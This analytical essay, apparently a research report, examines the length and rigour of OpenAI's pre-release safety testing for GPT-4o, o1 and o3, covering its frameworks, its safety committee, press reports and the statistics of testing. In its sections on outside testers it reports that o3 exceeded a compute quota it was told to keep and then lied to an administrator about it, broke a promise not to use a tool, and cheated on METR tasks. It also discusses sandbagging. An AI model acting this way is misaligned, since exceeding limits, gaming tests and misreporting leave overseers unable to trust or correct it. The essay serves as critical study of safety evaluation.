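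Both sets of results were reassuring, but they came after OpenAI had released the model, so they could not have affected the decision to launch. No one has suggested that they would have changed it had they come earlier. With GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center could at least test early versions of the model before its release. OpenAI described the outside work on GPT-4o as "an additional layer of validation". That is a fair description of a check made after the decision, but it does not support the idea that independent testers had examined the model's most dangerous abilities before the launch.

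The PDF and web versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o system card are both dated 8 August 2024, but their figures differ. According to the PDF, METR used 86 tasks from 31 families, while the web version lists 77 tasks from 30 families and omits the sentence comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4. On a general test for unsafe answers, the scores are 95% for text and 93% for audio in the PDF, but 99% and 100% in the web version. None of these differences would change a risk rating, but they make it hard to treat the card as a fixed record of what the testers found.

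### The voice mode waits

OpenAI did delay one part of GPT-4o, the voice mode, which it had shown in its webcast on 13 May and planned to give to a small group of paying users in late June. On 25 June it said on X that it needed another month to reach its standard for a launch. It said it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, as well as the user experience and the infrastructure needed to serve millions of people in real time. The first users got the voice mode on 30 July, and OpenAI began a wider release to paying subscribers in late September.

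Under the original plan, OpenAI would have released the voice mode to users just as the last red teamers were finishing. The extra month gave the company some time to act on what they had found.

Testing found that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the voice of the person it was talking to. In a recording that OpenAI published, the model suddenly exclaims "No!" and continues in a voice like the red teamer's. Someone who learned to trigger this deliberately could use it for fraud. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices and added a classifier that monitored the output and ended the conversation if the voice changed. In the company's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change, but it sometimes interrupted harmless conversations, especially in languages other than English.

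The card also compares an early version of the model with the released one on several other problems. When users asked GPT-4o to identify a person from a recording of their voice, the early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. On questions about a speaker's personal traits, such as their intelligence or accent, the rate of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI does not say how much of this improvement came during the extra month. Still, it shows why time between testing and release is useful, since developers have little chance to fix a fault like these if they find it in the final week.

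OpenAI released the voice mode with some problems unsolved. It had anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safeguards less reliable. Red teamers could get GPT-4o to repeat conspiracy theories, and worried that an emotional voice would make the theories more convincing. During early testing, OpenAI noticed people saying things that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It said these cases appeared benign and that it would study emotional reliance further. The Preparedness Framework had no category for emotional reliance, so no finding about it could have blocked the release under the framework's rules.

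It is hard to say how far the delay was a safety decision. OpenAI gave safety as one reason among several, and a company that lacked the servers for a real-time service would have had to wait anyway. Waiting was also much less damaging than it would have been in May, because OpenAI had already presented the voice mode the day before Google's conference and the text version was already bringing in users. The episode shows that the company would postpone an announced feature that was not ready, but not that the safety teams could have moved a date like 13 May, on which the leadership's plans for competing with Google depended.

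### The senators' letter and OpenAI's reply

On 22 July 2024, ten days after the Post's report, US senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices and its treatment of employees who raised concerns. Among other things, they asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release, whether the company would let government agencies test its next major model before deploying it, and whether it would honour an earlier pledge to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research.

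Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month, defending the company's safety procedures. Altman wrote on X on 1 August that OpenAI would allocate at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the company. He added that OpenAI was negotiating an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next major model. The institute announced the agreement on 29 August.

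Early access for a government institute would partly address the problem with GPT-4o, whose outside tests for autonomy came after the launch. But Altman did not say how long before a release the access would begin, or what OpenAI would do if the institute found something alarming. More computing power would help staff run more tests at once, but it would not give them more time to consider the results.

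The Preparedness team's representative had already told the Post that his colleagues did not want to repeat the single week of testing and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. This was only a statement of intent, and outsiders could not easily check whether the company acted on it because OpenAI did not routinely publish when its testers received a model. The public would have to rely on leaks to find out whether the next testing window was longer.

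OpenAI released o1 on 12 September, two months after the Post's report. According to Kahn and colleagues, a team was still working on 1 October to make the model's answers more helpful and safer, which OpenAI normally finished doing before a launch. The unfinished work is less worrying than it sounds, because OpenAI had released o1 only as a less capable "preview" and a smaller "mini" version. Kahn and colleagues did not report how long o1's safety tests lasted, so we cannot tell from their account whether the testers had more time than they had with GPT-4o.

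### The Safety and Security Committee

The most formal change was to the board's oversight of safety. On 28 May 2024, two weeks after the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman, to review its safety processes over 90 days. On 16 September the company announced that the committee would become a permanent oversight body without him. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI's leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. It would oversee launches with the full board, and could delay one until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

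On paper this added little to the board's powers, because the first Preparedness Framework already allowed the directors to reverse a decision by the leadership to release a model. But the new arrangement added a small group whose job was to review the evidence before each major launch, and which no longer included the chief executive. If it had existed in the spring, safety staff who failed to persuade Murati to move the date might have been able to appeal to it.

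The committee's usefulness would still have depended on what it was told and when. It was briefed by the company's leaders, who had set the launch date for GPT-4o and knew that testing time would be short. If they had briefed the committee the day before the launch and reported only low and medium scores, it would have had little reason to object. OpenAI did not say whether safety staff could take a disagreement to the committee themselves, or how many days the committee would have to study the results.

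The committee is not publicly known to have delayed any launch. It entered the dispute over o1 early on, when Kolter and Nakasone vouched for the company's testing, but the model had already been released. The clearest case of OpenAI withholding a major model over safety came two years later. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that the company cancelled a planned October release because the model did badly on tests of deception and of exceeding its instructions. Both articles cite Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, but neither mentions the committee.

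The committee may still have influence, because leaders who expect it to object may postpone a launch before it has to, and the public would never learn of this. Some critics doubt that it has the capacity to do much more. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in 2026, said that the committee "technically exists on paper" and cited a coalition's earlier warning about relying on a handful of part-time directors. By then, a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general had obliged OpenAI's foundation to staff the committee properly.

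## o3, April 2025: testers report having days, and OpenAI replies

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. Like o1, o3 is a reasoning model, which OpenAI trains to work through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In the video announcing o3, Altman said that "public safety testing" would start that day. According to a transcript on Coconote, he said that at this new level of capability OpenAI wanted to add a step to its testing procedure by letting outside researchers help.

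How much testing o3 received depends on who had access that winter and how much the model changed before April. If testers had spent all 117 days on the version OpenAI later released, o3 would have had nearly four months of testing, and complaints about having only a few days would make little sense.

### Early access

Researchers had until 10 January 2025 to apply. VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini* describes an online form where they gave their research focus, experience, papers and code, and chose between o3 and a smaller version, o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested designing new evaluations or building controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model could do serious harm without further safeguards. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) let researchers use the models only for safety research and allowed the company to interrupt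 or cancel their access.

Such a programme can reveal risks that a company's own staff have not thought of. But OpenAI described it as "not a replacement" for formal safety testing or red teaming, and the invitation gave no start date for access. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of when o3's formal testers first received the model.

### A different model in April

In posts that LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024) reproduced, OpenAI called the model it had shown in December "an early version" of o3. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a set of reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested that version for the announcement and the public version after the release. OpenAI confirmed to the nonprofit that they were different models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the main differences:

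| | Version shown in December 2024 | Version released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Computing power per answer | Up to nearly the maximum possible | Less; the December level is not available to users |
| Training on the puzzles | Included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset | No direct training, though some indirect exposure is likely |
| Further training | Not adapted for products | Fine-tuned for chat and other products |
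| ARC-AGI-1 score | 76% with low computing power, 88% with high | 41% on the low setting, 53% on the medium setting |

The scores do not prove that the released model was less capable in general. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the higher December score took 172 times as much computing power as the lower one, and the December model had been trained on many of the puzzles.

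For safety testing, the other differences matter more. Testers could not use a text-only model to find out how o3 would respond to a photograph of a laboratory set-up. Fine-tuning for chat can also change which requests a model refuses and how well it follows instructions. But tests of the December version could have shown roughly how much o3 knew about subjects such as virology. They might even have overstated the danger, since that version could use more computing power on each answer.

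OpenAI therefore had the winter months to build and rehearse its evaluations, and it got some early warning of what the model could do. That time counts fully as testing of the released model only from the point when a near-final version existed, and OpenAI did not give that date in o3's system card.

### The Financial Times report

On Friday 11 April, five days before the release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its newest models, compared with months in the past. It also reported that testers had fewer resources and that the tests had become less thorough.

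Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes these claims to eight people familiar with the matter. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes the eight as OpenAI staff or third-party testers. The Decoder also mentions a former technical employee, who may be one of the eight.

One person familiar with OpenAI's testing of o3 said that the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. This person said OpenAI wanted the model out faster because demand had grown, and called this "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". Windows Central added that o3 might come out the following week, which would leave testers less than a week for their checks. A person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only two months into the work, and accused OpenAI of not prioritising public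 safety at all.

The sources blamed competition. The Decoder names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep pace with, and TechBriefly adds DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hurry, as it did with GPT-4o. But none of these accounts describes a meeting or an instruction in which leaders cut testing time to launch earlier, as Fortune's source did for GPT-4o. The motive is the sources' interpretation, though a plausible one.

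The accounts of eight people are better evidence than those of the three who spoke to the Washington Post about GPT-4o, especially if the eight included both staff and outsiders. The two groups would have seen different parts of the process, though, because OpenAI's staff could test a model throughout its development, while outside testers had to wait for the company to give them access. Some testers also had more than a week. METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini spanned 15 days, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. "Just days" probably describes how long many testers had with a near-final model, not all the testing OpenAI did.

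The comparison with GPT-4's six months also overstates the difference, since those months included repairs and the outside experts worked part-time. The GPT-4 tester's recollection is more troubling than the number of days. If a dangerous ability takes two months of probing to find, a team with one week will probably miss it, however hard it works. Testers in 2025 knew what earlier teams had found, which helps with familiar dangers but much less with abilities that first appear in a new kind of model.

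OpenAI defended its methods and answered two technical complaints about how it tested. None of these accounts quotes the company as disputing the number of days.

### Fine-tuning for dangerous tasks

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had not kept a promise to test specially trained versions of its newer models. If testers ask a model how to grow a dangerous virus, a poor answer may only mean that nobody has trained it for that kind of work. So they train a copy of the model on expert solutions to similar laboratory problems and test the copy. If its score jumps, the original model was close to being dangerous, and anyone able to retrain it could take the same step. If the score barely moves, the testers have much better grounds for calling the model safe.

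OpenAI had made the promise in its first Preparedness Framework. Such tests are slow because they require custom datasets, outside experts and computing time. According to The Decoder, the newspaper found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. In its report on o3-mini, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for a newer model.

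Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had examined the same promise in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (Adler, 2025). He wrote that OpenAI was the only AI company to have made such a commitment, which he called laudable, but that its public reports did not make clear whether it was following through. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, commented below the post that when his team began work on such evaluations in 2022, it had expected fine-tuning to become standard. He had thought at the time that the tests would be "worse than useless" without it.

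A second commenter objected that nobody can test the most capable version of a model before release, because users will later build better tools around it. That is true, and it is a reason to be cautious about every score, but it does not explain why a company would not test a version it knows how to make.

OpenAI replied that no standard requires processes such as fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly. It was right that the industry had no such standard, but the complaint was that OpenAI had fallen short of its own written standard, which was still in force when the Financial Times published its article. OpenAI did not say in its reply whether it had fine-tuned o1 or o3-mini as promised.

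For o3, OpenAI used "custom post-training" to create, for example, a "helpful-only" version that, like the research version of GPT-4o, would answer dangerous questions. Testing such a version does not show how much better the model could become if it were trained on a dangerous task. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that o3's scores were a lower bound, and that further fine-tuning might bring out behaviour that neither its staff nor outside testers had seen.

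Four days after the article appeared, OpenAI changed the rule in its second Preparedness Framework. It committed to matching the effort of a realistic attacker, which includes fine-tuning a model "if the weights will be released". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can retrain it. In its list of changes, OpenAI describes the new text as giving more detail about elicitation and does not mention that it dropped the old promise. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Adler's complaint that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

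A reasonable argument for the narrower rule is that people who use o3 through OpenAI's website cannot retrain it, so testing a retrained version measures a danger they do not pose. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune a model, the new framework treats this as a significant change that may call for a new assessment.

The rule works less well against theft, because a thief who copied the weights could fine-tune the model freely. The score from fine-tuned versions helped determine how closely OpenAI had to guard a model under the first framework. The second framework requires OpenAI to apply stricter security controls once a model's capability is high, but OpenAI may now measure that capability without task-specific fine-tuning. A model that would become highly dangerous only after fine-tuning could therefore lack the stricter controls meant to stop someone from stealing and fine-tuning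 it.

### Tests on checkpoints

The other technical complaint was that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints and then released a later version. The former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, after a preview in September. The *o1 system card* reports that OpenAI ran the tests for disallowed content on the released version, but ran the Preparedness evaluations and outside red teaming on a near-final checkpoint. The two versions shared a base model. OpenAI had trained the later one a little more to follow instructions and formats better, and judged that the earlier results still applied.

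That judgement was probably right for biology, since a little training in following instructions is unlikely to teach a model much about viruses. It is less clearly right for tests of autonomy, some of which GPT-4o had failed by ignoring an instruction. A model that follows instructions better would make fewer such mistakes and might complete tasks that its predecessor could not. Whether a change is small depends on the danger being tested, and repeating the tests is the surest way to find out.

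Automatic tests are easy to repeat, and OpenAI did move toward repeating them. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports that, apart from some stated exceptions, all the evaluations were on the final model. For o3, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then did a last "sweep" on the launch candidates, the versions it was considering for release. If OpenAI completed that sweep on the version it released, the complaint mostly doesn't apply to the automatic tests.

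The concern about testing earlier versions still applies to work done by people, who cannot quickly repeat their tests on a new version. OpenAI gave outside organisations both early checkpoints and launch candidates of o3, but METR evaluated earlier checkpoints. Other red teamers, who looked for weaknesses in how o3 handled images, received several checkpoints in turn, and OpenAI pooled their ratings. The system card does not show which version produced a given unsafe answer, or whether OpenAI had fixed the problem by the launch.

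This complaint is closely related to the one about time. If the final version exists for only a week before the launch, testers can spend either months on a slightly different version or a week on the final one. To give them longer with the final version, OpenAI would have to stop changing the model earlier and leave it unreleased while they tested it. That would set OpenAI back weeks against its rivals and delay improvements, including some that make the model safer.

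### The case for automated testing

In its broader defence, OpenAI said that automating some of its tests had let it shorten safety testing, and that it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks, according to Windows Central. Johannes Heidecke, who then led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Much of the slow human work in an evaluation happens once, when people write it. OpenAI wrote a set of long biology questions and a detailed marking scheme with Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had also worked on GPT-4o's tests. It then had an older model, o1-preview, grade the answers. OpenAI checked those grades against a biosecurity expert's and adjusted both the scheme and the grader. For another test, 19 scientists with doctorates answered the questions so OpenAI could compare models with experts. Preparing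 tests like these can take weeks or months. Once they exist, computers can run them on each new checkpoint in hours, with many copies of the model answering at once.

If frequent runs have let staff watch a model's scores through months of training, the run in the final week mainly has to confirm that no score has jumped. Developers can also improve a reasoning model by training it further instead of building a new one from scratch, so each release may differ less from the one before it. On this view, the number of days between access and launch is a bad measure of safety work, and GPT-4's testers needed months partly because they had to invent their tests as they went.

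*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early review of the new rules, argues that the misuse of models in biology and hacking is a relatively small danger as long as OpenAI keeps the weights private, because the company would probably notice small-scale misuse first and could then withdraw the model. This means a dangerous ability that testers missed before launch would do less harm. However, OpenAI could not take back instructions for making a pathogen once somebody had them.

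Automation helps much less with discovering abilities that nobody has thought to test. A fixed set of questions measures what its writers had in mind, while the GPT-4 tester spent two months probing for things that nobody had yet written down. New features can also make an existing test unreliable. Because o3 could browse the web, it could look up the answers to some evaluations and score well without having the ability being tested. OpenAI had to decide case by case which results to discount, which takes people and time.

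OpenAI's automated tests don save outside testers much time. An independent organisation is useful partly because it brings its own tasks, tools and suspicions, and it can't apply them until it receives the model. Even if a company made its internal testing ten times faster, an outside tester could still have too few days to learn how the model behaves.

Heidecke's claim of a good balance is therefore more convincing for repeat measurements of known dangers than for the search for new ones. To judge it properly, outsiders would need to know how long OpenAI's staff spent on open-ended testing of o3 and which versions they tested.

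### The second Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times article and one day before it released o3 and o4-mini, the first major models it launched under the new rules. OpenAI had presumably finished most of its testing of o3 when it replaced the rules, and outsiders had a day to compare them with the old ones before the launch. The company is unlikely to have written such a long document in response to a newspaper story that week.

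#### Automated tests and frequent releases

OpenAI wrote the automation argument into its rules. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that OpenAI could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its evaluations had to keep up with this "faster cadence". OpenAI did not consider slowing its releases to allow time for testing.

The framework divides evaluations into two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automatic tests. Each has a score, set in advance, that suggests a model may have reached a dangerous level. "Deep dives" are slower studies that check whether the automatic tests measure the right things. They can include red teaming by experts, laboratory studies and assessments by independent organisations.

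Every model covered by the framework must go through the automatic tests. Staff put the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If no score reaches its warning level, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI can therefore launch a model on automatic tests alone without breaking its rules, provided the group is satisfied.

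The deep dives make this defensible, since an automatic test is only as reliable as the last thorough check on it. OpenAI called them "periodic" but did not say how often they would happen or what would require one before a launch. It also set no minimum testing window, so the changes would not have prevented the single week of testing for GPT-4o or the few days that testers reported for o3.

OpenAI also weakened its promises about outside review. Under the first framework, qualified independent auditors were to check its evaluations on a schedule set by the Safety Advisory Group, or when the leadership or board asked. Under the second, OpenAI will work with independent evaluators if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". No rule guarantees outside testers access to a model or a minimum amount of time to test it.

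Staff gained a clearer way to object. Any employee can report a possible breach of the framework, and OpenAI promised to investigate. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's results and of the advisory group's recommendation. But a rushed test is not a breach if the framework sets no time for it, and leadership still makes the final decision.

The new rules apply to every "frontier" model, meaning one of the company's most advanced, and to other releases that might plausibly reach a dangerous level. OpenAI decides which models qualify. In the same week, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful recent models.

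#### The removal of persuasion

The second framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research and dropped persuasion. The framework still covers only catastrophic harm, which must now also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided persuasion did not meet these criteria. It would deal with the risk by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating propaganda operations after a launch.

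Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called this a mistake while language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought persuasion could be seriously dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI found the change reasonable. He told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical attack. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced by OpenAI's reasoning. He asked o3 about it, and the response recommended restoring the category.

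The dispute over GPT-4o's persuasion scores supports both sides. It backs the claim that persuasion is hard to measure, but persuasion was also GPT-4o's riskiest category. Bogen warned in general terms about companies that play down a risk just as their models approach it.

The change also affects how long testing takes. Persuasion studies need human participants and sometimes a follow-up survey, as with GPT-4o's voice, and automation cannot shorten the wait between surveys. When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, it removed the tests least suited to a fast schedule from its release rules, whatever its reasons.

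#### High-risk models and rivals' releases

OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, which it said had played no practical part in its work. A model is now either below the "high" threshold, above it, or above a further "critical" threshold. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, after previously ruling out anything above medium. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied only to a model's score with safeguards in place.

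OpenAI changed how it decides whether safeguards are good enough. It now calls its old method, rerunning the evaluations on the protected model, flawed. Instead, staff write a second report on how someone might get round each safeguard and how well it holds up, and the advisory group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. This is probably a better test, since a clever user can still get answers from a model that refused every question in an evaluation. But it replaces a fixed limit with a judgement, which people close to a launch may find easier to bend.

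The clause on rivals drew the sharpest criticism. If another developer releases a model with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that OpenAI's restrictions protect the public less once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere.

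Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety commitments were fixed. The conditions partly address these criticisms, especially the promise to announce any change. But a requirement to be safer than the least careful competitor is weak if that competitor has almost no safeguards, so most of the protection depends on how honestly OpenAI assesses the overall risk.

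The clause covers only safeguards, but the Financial Times' sources complained that competition was shortening the tests. OpenAI needs no special permission to shorten an evaluation because a rival is about to launch a model, and it doesn't have to confirm anything about that model or tell the public.

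## What outside testers found in o3 in the time they had

Five outside organisations tested o3 before OpenAI released it. METR measured how well the model carried out long tasks on its own, Apollo Research looked for deception, and Pattern Labs, a security company, tested its hacking skills. The other two were government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. In o3's system card, OpenAI said how long testing lasted only for METR, whose work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days.

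OpenAI dated the card 16 April 2025, the day it released o3. OpenAI's web copy is dated 1 March 2024, which must be a mistake, since the company had not announced o3 by then. According to that copy, o3 is no longer in production, but the results still show how much testers could learn about a new model in a couple of weeks.

### METR's access to o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3

METR may have had o3 for longer than those 15 days. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes a three-week evaluation before the release. Both figures could be right if METR received the models about three weeks before the release and tested them for 15 days, but neither source gives a start date.

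OpenAI (2024) was more precise in the system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024. It listed the day METR received each version and the day METR's testing ended, 9 September. METR reported that it got an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's launch in February 2025.

| Version METR tested | Start of access | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Early o1-preview | 26 August 2024 | 15 days |
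| o1-mini | 28 August 2024 | 13 days |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 7 days |
| GPT-4.5, earlier checkpoint | A week before release | At most a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, earlier checkpoints | Not published | 15 days |

The figures for the first three versions count both the first and the last day. By this measure, METR had about as long with o3 as with o1-preview, and at least twice as long as with GPT-4.5. It is less clear how long METR had with the full o1, from December 2024. People in forum discussions have cited ten days, but that figure seems to refer to the September models.

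OpenAI did not shorten METR's testing between o1-preview and o3. The Financial Times' sources could still be right, because they were comparing OpenAI's newest models with GPT-4, and METR's week with GPT-4.5 fits their description of "just days" well. Other testers of o3 may have had less time than METR. OpenAI reported that outside red teamers had access to the September models from early August to mid-September, but it gave no such dates for o3.

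### Long tasks and cheating

METR gave o3 tasks in software engineering and AI research and estimated its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. This was about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both models did better than any other public model, and better than METR had projected from earlier trends.

The estimate is rough. In data that METR published two months later, o3's time horizon is 92 minutes, with a confidence interval from 46 to 169 minutes. In the same data, o1's is 39 minutes, o1-preview's is 22 and GPT-4o's is 9. METR could therefore be confident that o3 was far ahead of GPT-4o, but could not tell whether o3's time horizon was nearer to one hour or three. Newer models soon overtook o3, and the highest figure in METR's updated test of January 2026 was 5 hours 20 minutes, according to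 *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum post.

After the launch, a reader in the forum discussion *METR’s preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* asked about METR's limits on how much text a model could process during a task. The limit was 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) for o3 and 2 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 54 minutes. A METR employee replied that a higher limit probably wouldn't have helped Claude much, but that this assumption might be out of date and a colleague was checking it.

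o3 also tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts, seeking a high score without doing the task as intended. The Decoder gives a range of 1–2%. The rate varied a lot between tasks, and on one of them METR detected successful cheating in 5 of 24 attempts, or 21%. METR counted successful cheats as failures, so they did not inflate the time horizon.

METR did not think these results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. But a model that cheats on tests might also sandbag, meaning hide some of its ability to achieve a goal. METR noticed no deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but it might not have been visible there. According to OpenAI's summary, detecting it reliably would probably require analysing a model's internal reasoning. More time to study o3's outputs would not have solved that problem.

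### Deception

Apollo Research gave the models a goal, strongly urged them to pursue it, and observed what they did when a rule conflicted with it. In one test, the model had 100 credits of computing power for an urgent job that needed more, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500. When a system administrator in the scenario asked about the unusual figure, the model falsely reported that it had stayed within the limit. In another test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in return for administrator rights, then used the tool anyway.

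Apollo also instructed o3 to sabotage another AI system, for instance by planting a hidden weakness, and found that it could. Because o3 was following instructions, this tested only its ability.

o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on Apollo's scheming tests, so the results don't quite support The Decoder's description of o3 as probably OpenAI's riskiest model to date. Apollo thought the two models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by scheming, but considered smaller harms possible without proper monitoring, such as a model misleading a programmer about a mistake and leaving faulty code in place. OpenAI's summary does not include how many times Apollo ran each test or how often the deception occurred, so the examples show that the models could deceive users, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

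### Hacking, and the government institutes

Pattern Labs tested o3 on evading detection, attacking simulated networks, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Its average success rate was 51% for evasion and 29% for each of the other two skills. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

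That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on only four hard challenges. A model able to solve a quarter of all challenges at that level would fail all four in a random set about 32% of the time. The way o3 failed is also a reason for caution, because it sometimes treated a small setback as a serious failure and changed its whole strategy. A program that reminded it of its progress might have kept it on course, but testers need time to build one.

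The US institute received o3 to test its cyber and biological capabilities. The UK institute tested o3's cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and its autonomy, and received an early version of its safeguards.

### What a short test can prove

The testers' clearest findings were about things they saw o3 do. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a model can falsify a report, and a tester may find one early in testing. But OpenAI's rating of o3 depended on a claim that the model lacked certain capabilities. The company's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 did not reach the "high" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Failed attempts support that claim only to the extent that the testers tried often enough and in the right ways.

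Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 200 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n attempts is then 1 − (199/200)ⁿ. With 100 attempts, the chance is 39%, so testers would more likely than not see nothing. With 600 attempts, it is 95%.

If the testers don't see the behaviour in 600 attempts, they can be fairly confident that it occurs less than once in 200. But they can't rule out a rate of one in 2,000, which 600 attempts would miss about 74% of the time. With millions of users, even that rate would produce many cases a day.

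METR's finding on cheating fits this pattern. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 attempts, so METR did not need months to find it. METR might have missed a much rarer behaviour.

The calculation also assumes that the behaviour is equally likely in every attempt, but o3 cheated in 21% of attempts at one task and about 1% overall. How much cheating METR found therefore depended heavily on which tasks it happened to include.

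### Attempts and methods

Automation is a good way to make up for a shortage of attempts, which supports OpenAI's case for it, at least for behaviour it already tests for. When METR tested several Chinese models in the summer of 2025, it ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks. That made 1,048 attempts per model, enough for a more than 99% chance of revealing the one-in-200 behaviour. For o3, OpenAI's staff ran more than 100 hacking challenges 16 times each, which is at least 1,600 attempts.

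Elicitation is much harder to speed up. If a model fails a task because it misunderstands how to use a tool, most of another 500 attempts will fail too. Somebody has to read the records, work out what went wrong, change the set-up and start again.

METR's work on o1-preview shows how large the effect can be. With a basic agent program, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. After METR adapted the program, for example by having it choose among several options at each step, o1-preview did about as well as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR thought only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of the model, and it expected a little fine-tuning or more computing power per task to raise the results further. When its access ended, METR could not say with confidence how capable the models might be.

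The government institutes had a similar experience with the full o1, which they tested before its release during "a limited period of access" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff first ran the evaluations on a set of practice tasks and checked the results for problems that had hidden the model's abilities. They changed the prompts and test environments, then ran the full set. Some problems remained, so they returned to the practice tasks, made more changes and ran everything again.

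The early version of o1 often made errors in calling tools and formatting its answers, which left the institutes plenty to fix. It eventually solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, while the best older model solved 35%. The institutes warned that users would probably find further ways to improve the model's performance. They thought more testing time and resources, and a wider range of agent designs, would allow clearer conclusions.

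The testers who complained have the stronger case on this point. Two weeks may allow one or two rounds of revision, and the second round can't start until people have understood the results of the first. Experience with earlier models helps, since an agent program built for one reasoning model may suit the next. METR spent only about one workday on elicitation for each of the Chinese models, but it acknowledged that they might have performed much better with better agent programs.

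OpenAI's own staff could do this slow work over months of training, but part of an outside tester's job is to check whether they did it well. METR received only a subset of OpenAI's internal results for o3, and some help interpreting METR's own results.

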